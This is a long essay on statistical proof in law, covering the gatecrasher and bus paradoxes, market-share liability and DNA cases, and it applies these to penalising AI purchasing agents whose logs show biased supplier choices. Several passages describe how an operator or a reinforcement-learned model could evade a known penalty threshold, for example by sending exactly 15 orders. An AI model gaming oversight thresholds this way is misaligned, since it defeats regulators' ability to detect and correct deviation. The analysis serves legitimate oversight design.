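The argument began with criminal records. American courts usually consider a defendant's character when choosing a sentence, but in most cases a jury may not use it to decide guilt, even though it has some predictive value. In *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico explained this restriction by its effect on someone deciding whether to commit a crime. That person's record is already fixed, so if a jury can convict him because of it, he risks conviction whether or not he commits the crime and has less to lose by committing it.

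Enoch and colleagues apply this reasoning to John, a spectator deciding whether to pay or gatecrash. He has almost no influence on what the others do. If 98% of them gatecrash, the court will find against him even if he pays. If hardly any do, the statistics will help clear him even if he climbs the fence. In Cohen's version, where the organisers sue for the price of admission, a spectator who had paid would pay twice and a gatecrasher only once.

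A court that ignored the statistics and had no other evidence would never find against anyone, which wouldn't deter John either. Accepting the statistics weakens deterrence when better evidence is sometimes available. Suppose a camera catches 30% of the people who climb the fence. A court that relies only on the camera punishes 30% of gatecrashers and nobody who paid, which gives John a reason to pay. If the court also accepts the 98% figure, it punishes everyone, so John no longer has that reason.

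A count of correct verdicts can miss how those verdicts change people's incentives. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer used such a count to defend the accuracy of statistical verdicts. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* adapts it to a rodeo where 100 of 1,000 spectators paid. Finding against everyone produces 900 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones, while finding against nobody produces the reverse. But if spectators learn that the court will find against them anyway, the 100 who paid may stop paying. All 1,000 verdicts at the next rodeo would then be correct, but the law would no longer protect the organisers.

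In *Naked statistical evidence and incentives for lawful conduct*, Dahlman (2020) compares several explanations of the paradox and chooses the one based on incentives, arguing that verdicts based on naked statistics do not strengthen incentives to act lawfully. Enoch and Fisher also defend courts' reluctance on incentive grounds, but conclude that whether a court should admit statistical evidence depends on the type of offence.

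### The smallest penalty that deters

The argument relies on a difference between two probabilities: the chance of punishment after deviating, minus the chance of punishment after complying. Suppose an operator gains *g* by letting its agent deviate, and the penalty is *S*. Deviating raises the expected penalty by that difference multiplied by *S*. Complying is therefore the better choice, for an operator that cares only about money, when:

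*S* > *g* / (chance of punishment after deviating − chance after complying)

For the group charge, both chances are 100%, so the difference is zero and no penalty is large enough.

The purchasing agent's log gives a very different result. Suppose the penalty applies whenever the agent sends at least 16 of its 20 orders to supplier A. An agent that follows the 90% policy triggers it 95.7% of the time and a compliant one 0.6% of the time. The difference is 95.1 percentage points, so a penalty only slightly larger than the gain is enough. Other cut-offs give other penalties:

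| Orders to A that trigger the penalty | Chance after deviating | Chance after complying | Smallest penalty | Average cost to a compliant operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 98.9% | 2.1% | 1.03 × gain | 2.1% of the gain |
| 16 or more | 95.7% | 0.6% | 1.05 × gain | 0.6% of the gain |
| 18 or more | 67.7% | 0.02% | 1.48 × gain | 0.03% of the gain |
| All 20 | 12.2% | 0.0001% | 8.2 × gain | 0.0008% of the gain |

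The cut-off of 15 produces the largest difference because 15 is the lowest count that is more probable under the 90% policy than under the claimed one. Penalising any such count catches a larger share of deviating agents than of compliant ones. A court therefore maximises the difference by penalising every log with a likelihood ratio above 1, whatever the base rate. Sullivan proposed the same threshold for civil cases.

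Stricter cut-offs need larger penalties but cost compliant operators less on average. This seems to favour rare, very large penalties, although an operator that can't pay eight times its gain has less to fear from such a penalty than the formula assumes. Small deviations are also hard to deter. An agent that picks A 60% of the time sends 16 or more orders to A in only 5.1% of runs, which is 4.5 points more than a compliant agent, so the penalty has to be about 22 times the gain.

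The difference is not always exactly zero in cases based on group statistics. In Cohen's rodeo, 501 of the 1,000 spectators gatecrashed. If one of them had paid, exactly half would have gatecrashed, and the organisers would have lost their case against every spectator. But no spectator could know beforehand that the numbers would be so close. Even if each of the other 999 was equally likely to pay or gatecrash, the chance that exactly 500 of them would gatecrash is about 2.5%, so the penalty would have to be about 40 times the price of a seat to deter anyone.

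### A bus company that pays for every accident

In *Statistical Evidence*, an earlier draft of their article, Enoch and Fisher (2013) apply the same measure to Blue Bus. The company's incentive to take care depends on how much negligence raises its chance of being held liable. Relying on its market share makes it more likely to be held liable even when it is careful, so they conclude that this weakens its incentive. The smaller Red Bus company also has less incentive to take care, because its low market share helps it avoid liability.

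They are right about Red Bus, but their argument about Blue Bus overlooks the accidents that careful driving prevents. Suppose that each year Blue Bus causes 80 accidents and Red Bus causes 20, each doing $10,000 of damage, and that Blue Bus could halve its own number by taking more care:

| Rule | Blue Bus pays if careless | Blue Bus pays if careful | Saved by taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger company pays for every accident | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
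| Nobody pays without better evidence, and none exists | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The court always identifies the bus | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Under the first rule, Blue Bus has exactly as much reason to take care as it would if courts never made mistakes. The rodeo is different because all the other gatecrashers are still in their seats if John pays, whereas a company that prevents an accident also prevents the lawsuit. Enoch and colleagues concede that their argument may not apply where no crime would happen unless the accused committed it, and that the incentives of bus companies are an open question.

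The first rule still has drawbacks. Blue Bus pays $200,000 for accidents that Red Bus caused, which may raise Blue Bus's fares and send passengers to Red Bus, which has no legal reason to drive safely. Enoch and Fisher add that companies might try to keep their market share below half.

In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue that earlier work on incentives "goes wrong in some important ways". They find that incentives support statistical liability much more strongly in lawsuits over toxic substances than in the bus case. One reason to agree is that a chemical company's conduct helps determine the statistics. If it makes its product safer, fewer exposed people fall ill, and the relative risk may drop below the threshold of 2 that some American courts require.

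The deterrence argument also counts against evidence of motive, which courts accept. A motive, like a criminal record, exists before the crime, so convicting someone because of a motive would deter no better than convicting them because of a record. Using records as evidence also gives people a reason not to commit a first crime, because the record will count against them later. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge both points.

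Incentives also cannot explain why people deny knowing that a lottery ticket has lost. Enoch and colleagues therefore use sensitivity to explain the intuition and incentives to justify the legal rule. They argue that the two are connected. While John is deciding whether to pay, he can think, "If I pay, they won't punish me." If he gatecrashes, the court can express the same fact at his trial as "If he had paid, we would not have punished him," and this fact makes the verdict sensitive. They accept that where the incentives don't matter, or other practical reasons outweigh them, the law has no reason to reject insensitive evidence.

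### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied penalties that follow improbable outcomes whether or not anyone is guilty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that a firm secretly overproduced or that demand was weak.

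The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all switch to the higher output they would choose if they were competing, which lowers everyone's profits. After a fixed time they return to the agreement. If the firms value future profits as highly as present ones, Green and Porter's formula gives each firm this average monthly profit:

average profit = *w* + (*c* − *w*)/(1 + *L* × *F*)

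Here *w* is the monthly profit during a price war, *c* is the average monthly profit outside a price war, *L* is the length of a price war in months, and *F* is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in any given month outside a price war.

Suppose a firm that keeps to the agreement earns 10 a month, with a 5% chance each month of setting off a price war. A firm that overproduces earns 12, but raises the chance to 35%. During a price war every firm earns 6.

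| Length of price war | Average profit if the firm keeps to the agreement | Average profit if it always overproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| 2 months | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 6 months | 9.1 | 7.9 |

A price war must last at least two months to deter overproduction. Longer ones also work, but they waste more of the cartel's profits. Weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in 5% of normal months, so a price war breaks out after 20 normal months on average, even though no firm ever overproduces.

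Every firm can do this calculation, so each knows that the others had no reason to overproduce and that a low price reflects only weak demand. Each still joins the price war, because while the others are producing more, its best choice is to do the same. If the firms instead ignored low prices whenever they trusted one another, overproducing would carry no risk, and they would no longer have grounds for that trust.

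The price war punishes the whole group because the firms in this model cannot single out one firm. It still deters them because the cartel is small enough for each firm's output to affect the price. Overproducing raises the chance of punishment by 30 percentage points, whereas one more gatecrasher among 1,000 spectators usually changes nothing. Group evidence therefore deters more when each member's conduct can alter it more.

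Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, describes a relationship more like the one between a regulator and an operator. An employer can see whether a worker succeeds or fails at each task, but not how hard the worker tries. After a set number of tasks, the employer counts the successes. If there are enough, a new review period begins on the same good terms; otherwise, both sides spend a period on worse terms before starting again. Radner compares this to the control charts that factories use to monitor quality. If both sides care enough about the future, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to an efficient arrangement. The threat of worse terms is weaker the more the worker discounts the future, because reliable evidence takes time to accumulate. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, had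 obtained a similar approximate result for relationships of limited length.

A worker who is well ahead can slack off until the next review, so the employer can be less sure than Green and Porter's firms that nobody slacked. The penalty depends only on the count, not on what the employer believes. An operator can exploit a known cut-off in the same way. If the penalty starts at 16 orders to A, the operator can have its agent send exactly 15 and always avoid the penalty, while a compliant agent triggers it in 0.6% of runs. The 95.7% figure holds only for an agent that keeps choosing A with 90% probability.

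Keeping the review secret may help. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, confirm that an employer who observes performance privately can achieve more than when everyone sees the same results, but they find that the gain in efficiency is small under a technical condition. Recording the agent's random draws would close this loophole.

### Who can change the policy

None of these writers discusses AI agents, but the measure also applies to them if the penalty falls on someone who can foresee it and change the policy. Shutting down one copy of the purchasing agent leaves the other copies running on the same weights. Fining the operator is more useful, since the operator can rewrite the instructions, add a random number generator or choose another model. If the bias comes from training, only the developer may be able to remove it, and a fine on operators affects the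 developer only if operators switch to another developer.

A penalty can also reduce honest mistakes. Suppose an operator that doesn't mean to favour anyone thinks there is a 30% chance that its untested model picks A 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that it chooses evenly. A $1,000 test would reveal the bias and let the operator correct it. With the cut-off at 16, the chance of a penalty is about 29.1% without the test and 0.6% with it, so testing is worthwhile if the penalty is more than about $3,500.

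Developers can also penalize the model itself through reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it leads to higher rewards. If every agent in a fleet loses the same reward whatever it does, the penalty doesn't teach the model to prefer one action over another. Penalizing only the agents that send 16 or more orders to A can teach the model to send fewer, though it may learn to stop at 15.

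Group statistics can be useful if innocent people have a way to clear themselves. If the rodeo had issued tickets, the court could presume that everyone gatecrashed and excuse anyone who produced a stub. Whether someone was punished would then depend almost entirely on whether they had paid. Similarly, a regulator that found 99 of 100 agents deviating could announce that it would penalise every operator unable to produce verifiable random draws. A compliant operator could avoid the penalty by recording its draws. This works only if operators know about the rule beforehand, since they can't record draws for orders already placed.

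### A penalty without a finding of guilt

A regulator could copy the cartel's approach. The operator would agree in advance to pay a fixed charge whenever its agent sent at least 16 of 20 orders to A. To collect, the regulator would only have to prove how many orders went to A, which the log records directly. It would not need to believe that the accused did wrong, so the conditions on that belief (sensitivity, knowledge and normic support) would not apply.

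It also wouldn't matter much for deterrence if most of the agents the charge penalised were compliant. If only one agent in 1,000 followed the 90% policy, about 86% of those penalised would be compliant, but the difference in punishment would still be 95.1 points. The more operators the charge deters, the less likely it is that an agent it penalises is guilty. If it deterred every operator, all the remaining penalties would fall on compliant agents, as they do in Green and Porter's cartel.

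Faults also weaken incentives less than they weaken proof. If supplier B's website is down in one run in ten, and every agent then sends all its orders to A, the log becomes much weaker proof that an agent deviated, but the difference in punishment falls only to about 86 points.

The charge avoids the epistemic objections because it doesn't settle whether the agent really deviated, which was the question the court faced. If supplier B sues for lost business, it has to show that the agent did, and a customer deciding whether to trust the operator also wants to know. A regulator that collects the charge and then calls the operator dishonest has made an accusation that needs evidence. Enoch and colleagues leave open whether blame requires knowledge. If it does, a criminal conviction would still face the epistemic objections because it expresses blame.

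A simpler charge shows that deterrence can't be all that matters in a verdict. Suppose the regulator charged the operator for every order to A. The charge would apply to 90% of the agent's orders if it deviated and 50% if it complied, so a charge of more than 2.5 times the average gain per order from deviating would deter it. But nobody would regard one order to A as proof of wrongdoing, and the charge would just be a tax on using supplier A.

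Regulators may also find it hard to keep to such a scheme. A regulator gains nothing by penalising an operator it believes to be innocent, whereas each firm in a cartel has its own reason to join the price war once the price has fallen. The regulator can safely excuse operators whose recorded draws prove they complied, since a deviating operator couldn't produce such a record. But if it excused everyone with a plausible story about bad luck, deviating operators could tell the same story, and the charge would no longer deter them.

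## Fairness to the accused and to the injured

A verdict based on bare statistics may weaken deterrence, but that harms the public rather than the defendant. If this were the only objection, the defendant would have no special standing to complain, as Di Bello and O’Neil (2020) point out in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*. Yet many people feel that such a verdict wrongs the defendant in particular. Philosophers have explained this feeling in several ways, each of which depends on a premise that may not hold for an AI agent.

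### Treating a free choice as predictable

Wasserman (1991) argued in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* that statistical proof conflicts with the law's commitment to treat a defendant as "an autonomous individual, free to determine and alter his conduct at each moment". On this view, a court that finds against a spectator because most of the crowd gatecrashed treats him as if he could not choose his own conduct.

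This argument works only if inferring what someone did from what his group did denies that he had a choice. That is doubtful, because a court can believe that most spectators freely chose to climb the fence and that this one probably made the same choice. Di Bello and O'Neil suggest that treating someone as an individual only means staying open to evidence that he is an exception. An employer fails to do this if it rejects an applicant for an old conviction and ignores his long record of good conduct since. A court that uses statistics still treats the defendant as an individual if it listens to his evidence.

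The legal scholar Amit Pundik defends a stronger premise in *Freedom and generalisation* (2017). He argues that some generalisations about behaviour presuppose that a cause made the person act, whereas a criminal conviction presupposes that the person acted freely. He illustrates this in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* with a man called Stephen. Exposure to a certain kind of radiation always causes skin blotches, and in 80% of cases it also causes an irresistible urge to attack people. A prosecutor cites Stephen's blotches as evidence that he committed an assault. If the radiation made him do it, he is not culpable, and if it didn't, the 80% figure is misleading about him. Either way, the court should not use the blotches to convict him.

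An irresistible urge would excuse anyone, so the example shows little about weaker influences, such as living in a neighbourhood with a lot of crime. To cover those, Pundik proposes that free actions have no probabilities. He doesn't prove this, but argues that it would explain why criminal courts are so hostile to predictive evidence. The proposal is hard to accept for everyday habits. If someone drinks coffee almost every morning, we can predict that they will do so tomorrow, so Pundik has to say that they don't drink it freely in the sense that matters for blame.

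In *Generalisations, Causal Relationships, and Moral Responsibility*, Picinali (2016) objects that several prominent theories of responsibility don't require this kind of freedom. The philosopher Jay Wallace, for example, holds that people are responsible if they can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly, even if earlier events determined what they would do.

Pundik's argument also seems not to apply to the prisoners in the yard. He accepts that if nine of the ten balls in a jar are blue, a ball picked at random has a 90% chance of being blue, and that this assumes nothing about causes because someone has already counted the balls. The figure of 99 attackers is also a count, and it includes the accused. His argument therefore applies to crime rates and criminal records, which courts use to draw conclusions about people outside the group observed.

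### Who runs the risk of error

Di Bello and O'Neil base their own objection on equality. In 1992 the police arrested Neng Vue and Lee Vue, two brothers of Hmong ancestry, after a package of raw opium arrived at the Minneapolis apartment they rented. At trial, an expert testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. On those figures, a Hmong person was 297 times as likely as anyone else to be smuggling opium. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions.

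Di Bello and O'Neil argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They imagine a state that gives college graduates juries of twelve and everyone else juries of six, which makes the less educated easier to convict. The state does this because guilty people without a college education reoffend more often, so mistakenly acquitting them leads to more crime. An innocent defendant with a six-person jury could reasonably complain, even if the state cared about everyone equally and had only weighed the harm of mistaken convictions against the harm of mistaken acquittals.

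Profile evidence creates the same inequality. In an example from Di Bello and O'Neil, two suspects are equally likely to be guilty until the court learns that one of them fits a profile that makes violence 200 times more likely. The probability of his guilt then rises from 50% to 99.5%. Only innocent men who fit the profile are exposed to that inference. A witness can mistake anyone for the culprit, so Di Bello and O'Neil think testimony spreads the risk evenly, as long as the court gives it the right weight.

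This explains why the evidence against the Vue brothers seems unfair, but it explains the prison yard case less well. The innocent prisoner faces the same evidence as the other 99, and nobody could have predicted what kind of person he would be.

*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* appeals to a different right, the right to security. It holds that because trials can harm people, the state must guard against harming them wrongfully, and that a court relying on statistics leaves open a possibility of innocence that the state cannot ignore. But testimony leaves open that possibility too, so this account still needs one of the epistemic explanations of why statistics are worse.

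### Resentment based on statistics

Suppose nearly everyone at your workplace speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre think it would be ridiculous to resent one particular colleague on that basis alone. If a reliable friend told you what that colleague had said, your resentment could be justified, even if the probability that she had spoken ill of others was no higher.

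This becomes an objection to verdicts only if a verdict expresses something like resentment. A criminal conviction plausibly does, but philosophers disagree about whether civil judgments involve blame.

Enoch and Spectre also doubt that the problem is wronging people. Admiring a particular philosopher's courage just because most philosophers are courageous seems equally silly, and it wrongs nobody. The problem doesn't extend to every use of statistics, since a doctor with no other evidence should use them to diagnose a patient. But it seems to matter whether the subject is a person. Many people would object to choosing a classmate for a maths assignment because children of Asian descent are better at maths on average, but not to choosing an Asian car because Asian cars tend to use less fuel. Enoch and Spectre find no single principle behind all these reactions.

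### The claim of the injured person

All these objections concern the accused. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing statistical proof can be a serious injustice to the person who was harmed. He calls a case an epistemic gap if someone has wrongfully caused harm, the wrongdoer belongs to a known group, and no ordinary evidence can show which member it was. If statistics can never be sufficient proof, every victim in such a case loses.

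His main example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women in the mid-twentieth century to prevent miscarriage. About thirty years later, the public learned that it had caused cancer in some of the women's daughters. The manufacturers had been negligent in testing and advertising the drug, but a daughter usually could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court introduced market-share liability, which requires each company to pay a portion of the damages equal to its market share.

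Market-share liability does not require a finding that a particular company probably made the pills. A company with 20% of the market probably didn't make them. If no company had more than half the market, a court that applied the balance of probabilities to each company would have to dismiss every claim, even though it knew one of the companies was responsible.

Under full liability, one defendant can owe the entire loss. British courts applied this rule to mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in a line of cases beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* in 2002. Workers had often breathed asbestos dust at several companies and couldn't prove whose dust had made them ill. According to Ross, they could recover the full loss from any negligent employer that had materially increased the risk, and that employer could then seek contributions from the others. Lord Bingham held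 that any injustice to employers was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

Full liability and market-share liability divide the cost of error differently. In Ross's version of the bus case, Blue Bus runs 65% of the buses and Red Bus runs 35%. Suppose they cause 100 untraceable accidents in those proportions, each doing $10,000 of damage. If the larger company always pays in full, Blue Bus pays $1,000,000 for $650,000 of harm and Red Bus pays nothing. If each company pays its market share, each pays for the harm it caused, and the victims are still fully compensated. But if Red Bus goes bankrupt, market-share liability leaves the victims $350,000 short, while full liability makes Blue Bus cover that loss.

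Ross thinks shares are also fairer than dismissal in a single accident. Dismissing the case leaves a $10,000 wrong uncorrected. With shares, Red Bus wrongly pays $3,500 if a blue bus was responsible, and Blue Bus wrongly pays $6,500 if a red one was. By that measure, though, making Blue Bus pay everything is better than either. The wrong company then pays $10,000 in 35% of cases, an average of $3,500 per case, compared with $4,550 under shares. The case for shares is strongest when there are many accidents, or when one large wrongful payment is worse than several small ones.

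Every DES manufacturer had been negligent, but only one of the bus companies was, so market-share liability makes companies that did nothing wrong pay for part of the accident. Ross replies that companies with similar safety standards expose pedestrians to similar risks per bus, and that a company with better standards can prove it. He adds that bus companies could easily install trackers, so they are partly responsible for the missing evidence. Neither reply helps the organisers of Cohen's rodeo, because spectators who paid did not behave like those who climbed the fence, and the organisers themselves decided not to issue tickets.

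### When the accused is an AI agent

These philosophers wrote about people and companies, so their premises need to be tested again on the purchasing agent. The agent's policy is by definition a set of probabilities, and the operator announced a 50% probability for supplier A. An accuser who calculates with that number doesn't deny anyone's freedom, so Pundik's objection doesn't apply to the policy charge. It does apply if the accuser alleges that the operator lied and cites how many other operators lie as evidence, because lying is a human choice.

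The objection from resentment also applies mainly to the operator. A customer who avoids a model because its agents often deviate acts like the car buyer. Whether AI systems have moral status is disputed, but a mistaken accusation can be unfair either way because it harms people.

The operator may pay damages or lose business, and its customers may lose a service they depend on. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that without clear attribution, sanctions may unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour they did not program. If someone tampered with one copy's instructions and a regulator responded by withdrawing the model, everyone using the unaffected copies would lose it too.

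Base rates can make the risk of a mistaken finding unequal. Suppose a court upholds a policy charge only if the probability of deviation is at least 90%, and the only alternative to compliance is a policy of choosing A 90% of the time. Among agents built on one company's model, one in 100 deviates, so 18 orders to A out of 20 are enough to uphold the charge. Among agents built on a rival's model, one in 1,000 deviates, so the court needs 19. A compliant agent is about ten times as likely to send at least 18 orders to A as at least 19, so an honest operator that uses the first model faces about ten times the risk of a mistaken finding as one that uses the second.

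The court could remove this inequality by requiring 19 orders from everyone, but it would then catch 39% of the deviating agents built on the first model, rather than 68%. The honest operator's complaint is also weaker than the Vue brothers' was, because an operator can switch models or record its agent's random draws, while nobody can change their ancestry. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects only to uneven risks that people face because of protected or socially salient characteristics, and a choice of model would not normally be such a characteristic.

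Ross's argument matters to supplier B. Suppose the operator had promised B an even chance at every order, and B has proved the policy charge. B should have received about 10 of the 20 orders but received 2, so it lost about 8. If the deviation never moved orders from A to B, each of the 18 orders to A has only a 44% chance of being one B should have received. A court that demanded proof for each order would therefore award B nothing, but one that followed the reasoning in *Sindell* could award 44% of the profit on each of the 18 orders, which adds up to the profit on 8. No honest operator would have to pay, because B has already proved that this operator's agent deviated.

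If one operator runs all the suspected agents, B may not need statistics to show who should pay. OpenAI ran every agent in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a claim for damages against the company would not depend on which agents took part. Liability is harder to show when the agents belong to different operators. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that some harms may be visible only across a population of agents, so that no individual instance supports a claim.

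For such cases, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests copying the American rules on cleaning up pollution, under which each contributor pays its share unless it can show that it owes less. Another model is the American vaccine injury fund, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) instead favours full liability for generative AI, so that victims don't lose out when one defendant can't pay. This would apply only to deployers and users who had been negligent, but could still be a heavy burden for a small company that was only slightly at fault.

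### Lighter penalties and weaker evidence

Damages are only one possible consequence. Customers may stop using the agent, a marketplace may exclude it, its operator may lose its reputation, or a regulator may order a shutdown. Di Bello and O'Neil think a lower standard of proof for minor charges need not be unfair, because a mistaken conviction does less harm. The formula for standards of proof also gives a lower standard when a mistaken penalty does less harm. If wrongly suspending an agent for a day costs $1,000 and leaving a deviating one running costs $4,000, suspension is worthwhile once the probability of deviation exceeds 20%. Eighteen orders to A give a 61% probability of deviation when one agent in 1,000 deviates. That would justify the suspension, but not a permanent shutdown that required 90%.

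*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes sanctions that increase from warnings and rate limits to suspensions and bans. Some of these contain the damage even if they deter no one. A marketplace can limit an agent's orders while it investigates, without declaring that the agent did anything wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead let other parties restrict an agent's standing only after someone had verified the breach, and they would restore it once the operator had put things right. That seems a sensible rule for lasting restrictions, but waiting for verification could allow more harm while an agent is still placing orders.

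Lost reputation can be a heavy penalty, even without a public accusation. If every customer avoids an agent because there is a 20% chance that it deviated, its operator goes out of business, even though four out of five operators in that position are innocent.

Honest operators may suffer most from false accusations. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), whoever controls an agent may be able to abandon it and easily start again under a new identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to closing a company and opening a new one to escape debts. An operator that has spent years building a good name loses far more from a false accusation than one that planned to discard its name. A deposit would reduce this difference. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one scheme in which agents post collateral against the damage they might cause, and those with poor reputations must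 post more. A marketplace could ask for a larger deposit after a suspicious log and return it if the operator's records cleared the agent. A wrongly suspected operator would then lose only the use of its money for a while.

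## Where courts and tribunals have accepted statistical proof

Betty Smith lost her case against Rapid Transit in 1945, with little evidence except that no other company was licensed to run buses on that street. Courts since have not followed a single rule. Some have let a case go ahead on little more than a percentage, while others have rejected careful statistics. The international chess federation, FIDE, has gone further than most by writing a rule for how improbable a player's moves must be before it presumes cheating.

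### Nine trucks in ten

In November 1974 a sheet of ice came off a passing truck in Michigan and shattered the windscreen of a Volkswagen. Joyce Kaminsky, who was in the car, lost her right eye. Witnesses could identify the truck only by its yellow colour and the logo of the rental company Hertz. Hertz owned about 90% of the trucks with this colour and logo. The rest belonged to licensees or franchisees, or were trucks Hertz had sold without removing the logo. The trial judge ruled for Hertz without a trial, reasoning that a verdict against it would be guesswork.

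In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling but did not hold Hertz liable. It created a rebuttable presumption that Hertz owned or controlled the truck. Hertz could offer contrary evidence for a jury to weigh, and the plaintiffs still had to prove their case overall. The judges thought that a company that advertises its name on a vehicle should answer for that vehicle. They added that Hertz could check its business records, whereas an injured motorist might never find out who owned the truck.

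The 90% figure is better evidence than Blue Bus's share of the traffic. It covers only trucks that looked like the one the witnesses saw, so it includes an observation of the accident, as does the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time when she names Blue Bus. The logo also passes Thomson's causal test, because Hertz's ownership would explain why the truck carried it. Two witnesses had also followed the truck for about two miles without seeing another name on it, although Michigan law required the owner's name in letters at least three inches high. The case is therefore a weak precedent for finding liability on statistics alone.

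### One smuggler and 117 others

Charles Shonubi, the toll collector whom customs officers caught with 427.4 grams of heroin, was convicted only for the heroin he carried that day. Federal sentencing rules also let the judge count earlier smuggling. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced him to 151 months. The sentencing range for the last trip alone would have been 78 to 97 months. An appeals court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or testimony about Shonubi's own dealings. Weinstein then heard from several statisticians, used the data on 117 other smugglers to estimate a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, and imposed the same sentence.

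In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the Second Circuit overturned this sentence too, because the data showed what 117 other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an estimate. Shonubi had swallowed 103 balloons, and a chemist had weighed the heroin in four chosen at random and used their weight to estimate the total. The appeal judges replied that Shonubi had never objected to that estimate, and that it rested on his own conduct. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, gave a better reason for treating the two estimates differently. Four balloons picked at random are a fair sample of the 103, but nobody picked the other trips or the other smugglers at random, so they may differ from Shonubi's earlier trips in ways that affect the amount.

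The judges also relied on the fact that the sentencing rules punished uncharged smuggling as severely as smuggling that a jury had found proved. The ruling is therefore not a general ban on statistics. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), the Second Circuit still required specific evidence of drug quantities, but it also allowed evidence from which a quantity could be "logically approximated or extrapolated".

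The purchasing agent's log is like Shonubi's balloons, because it records the agent's own choices. A base rate taken from other operators' agents is like the data on the 117 smugglers. A court that followed *Shonubi* might therefore accept the likelihood ratio calculated from the log but reject prior odds based on that base rate. It might also refuse to infer last year's orders from this year's log, because the first appeal rejected a calculation based entirely on what Shonubi himself had carried.

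### DNA as the only evidence

In *Lashley, Regina v* (2000), the only evidence was DNA on a cigarette at the crime scene, and seven to ten men in the United Kingdom would have had the same profile. England's Court of Appeal held that the judge should have withdrawn the case from the jury. If those men were equally likely to be guilty, each had at most a 14% probability of guilt, so a probabilist would agree with the ruling. But the court also required some independent evidence linking the defendant to the crime.

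In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal dropped that requirement for much stronger matches. A man had opened Janice Carr's car door near a London station and robbed her of her necklace. DNA on the door handle matched Jonathan Tsekiri, with a match probability of one in a billion. Carr did not pick him out when the police asked her to identify the robber. The judges accepted that nothing else connected him to the crime, but they upheld his conviction. The robber had certainly touched the handle, an expert thought it unlikely that someone else had carried Tsekiri's DNA there, and Tsekiri offered no explanation. The judges said that each case would depend on such facts, including how easily the object could have been moved.

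In *Jones v R* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided that a DNA match of the same strength was not enough. Someone had left a home-made hand grenade outside a house in Warrington, and its firing pin carried DNA from at least three people. The result was a billion times more likely if William Jones was one of them than if he was not. But someone who had shaken his hand could have carried his DNA to the grenade without Jones ever touching it. Experts for both sides agreed that they had no scientific basis for weighing that possibility in this case. The trial judge had treated the fact that Jones came from Warrington as evidence against him, but the appeal judges thought it made an innocent transfer more likely, since he could easily have met one of the conspirators.

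The prosecution conceded that it could show only that direct contact was more probable than indirect. The judges quashed the conviction, writing that "Probability is insufficient for conviction of guilt." In this case that meant "more likely than not" is too low a standard for a criminal court, which a probabilist would accept. It was not an objection to all statistical proof. The billion-to-one figure concerned whose DNA was on the pin, and nobody had a figure for how it got there. An agent's log can likewise show that the agent's choices favoured supplier A, but not why.

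In *State v. Abdelmalik* (2008), a Missouri Court of Appeals case, the DNA sample helped to answer that second question. An attacker strangled a young woman in her apartment in 1980, and in 2003 investigators matched skin and blood from under her fingernails to Dawud Abdelmalik. Only one person in a quintillion (a billion billion) would have that profile. The sample contained more than eight times as much DNA as a casual touch can transfer, which suggested she had scratched him. The court upheld his conviction and held that DNA alone could be sufficient in such circumstances, citing similar rulings from New York, Texas, Tennessee and a federal appeals court. In *State of Missouri v. Freeman*, the state's supreme court likewise found that a jury "had a sufficient basis" to convict a man who argued that his DNA could have reached the scene earlier. Under these rulings, a jury may convict on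 DNA but doesn't have to.

The Missouri judges in *Abdelmalik* described the one-in-a-quintillion figure as the likelihood that somebody else was the source. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as confusing the probability that an innocent person would match with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. The confusion hardly matters at one in a quintillion, unless the laboratory made a mistake. It matters more at one in a million, because about 60 people in a country of 60 million would match.

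The fallacy is more dangerous when the figure is also wrong. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring treats the deaths as independent, although brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would have meant little until compared with the chance that a mother kills two of her children, which is also tiny. The jury convicted Clark, but an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

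### Chess moves as a log

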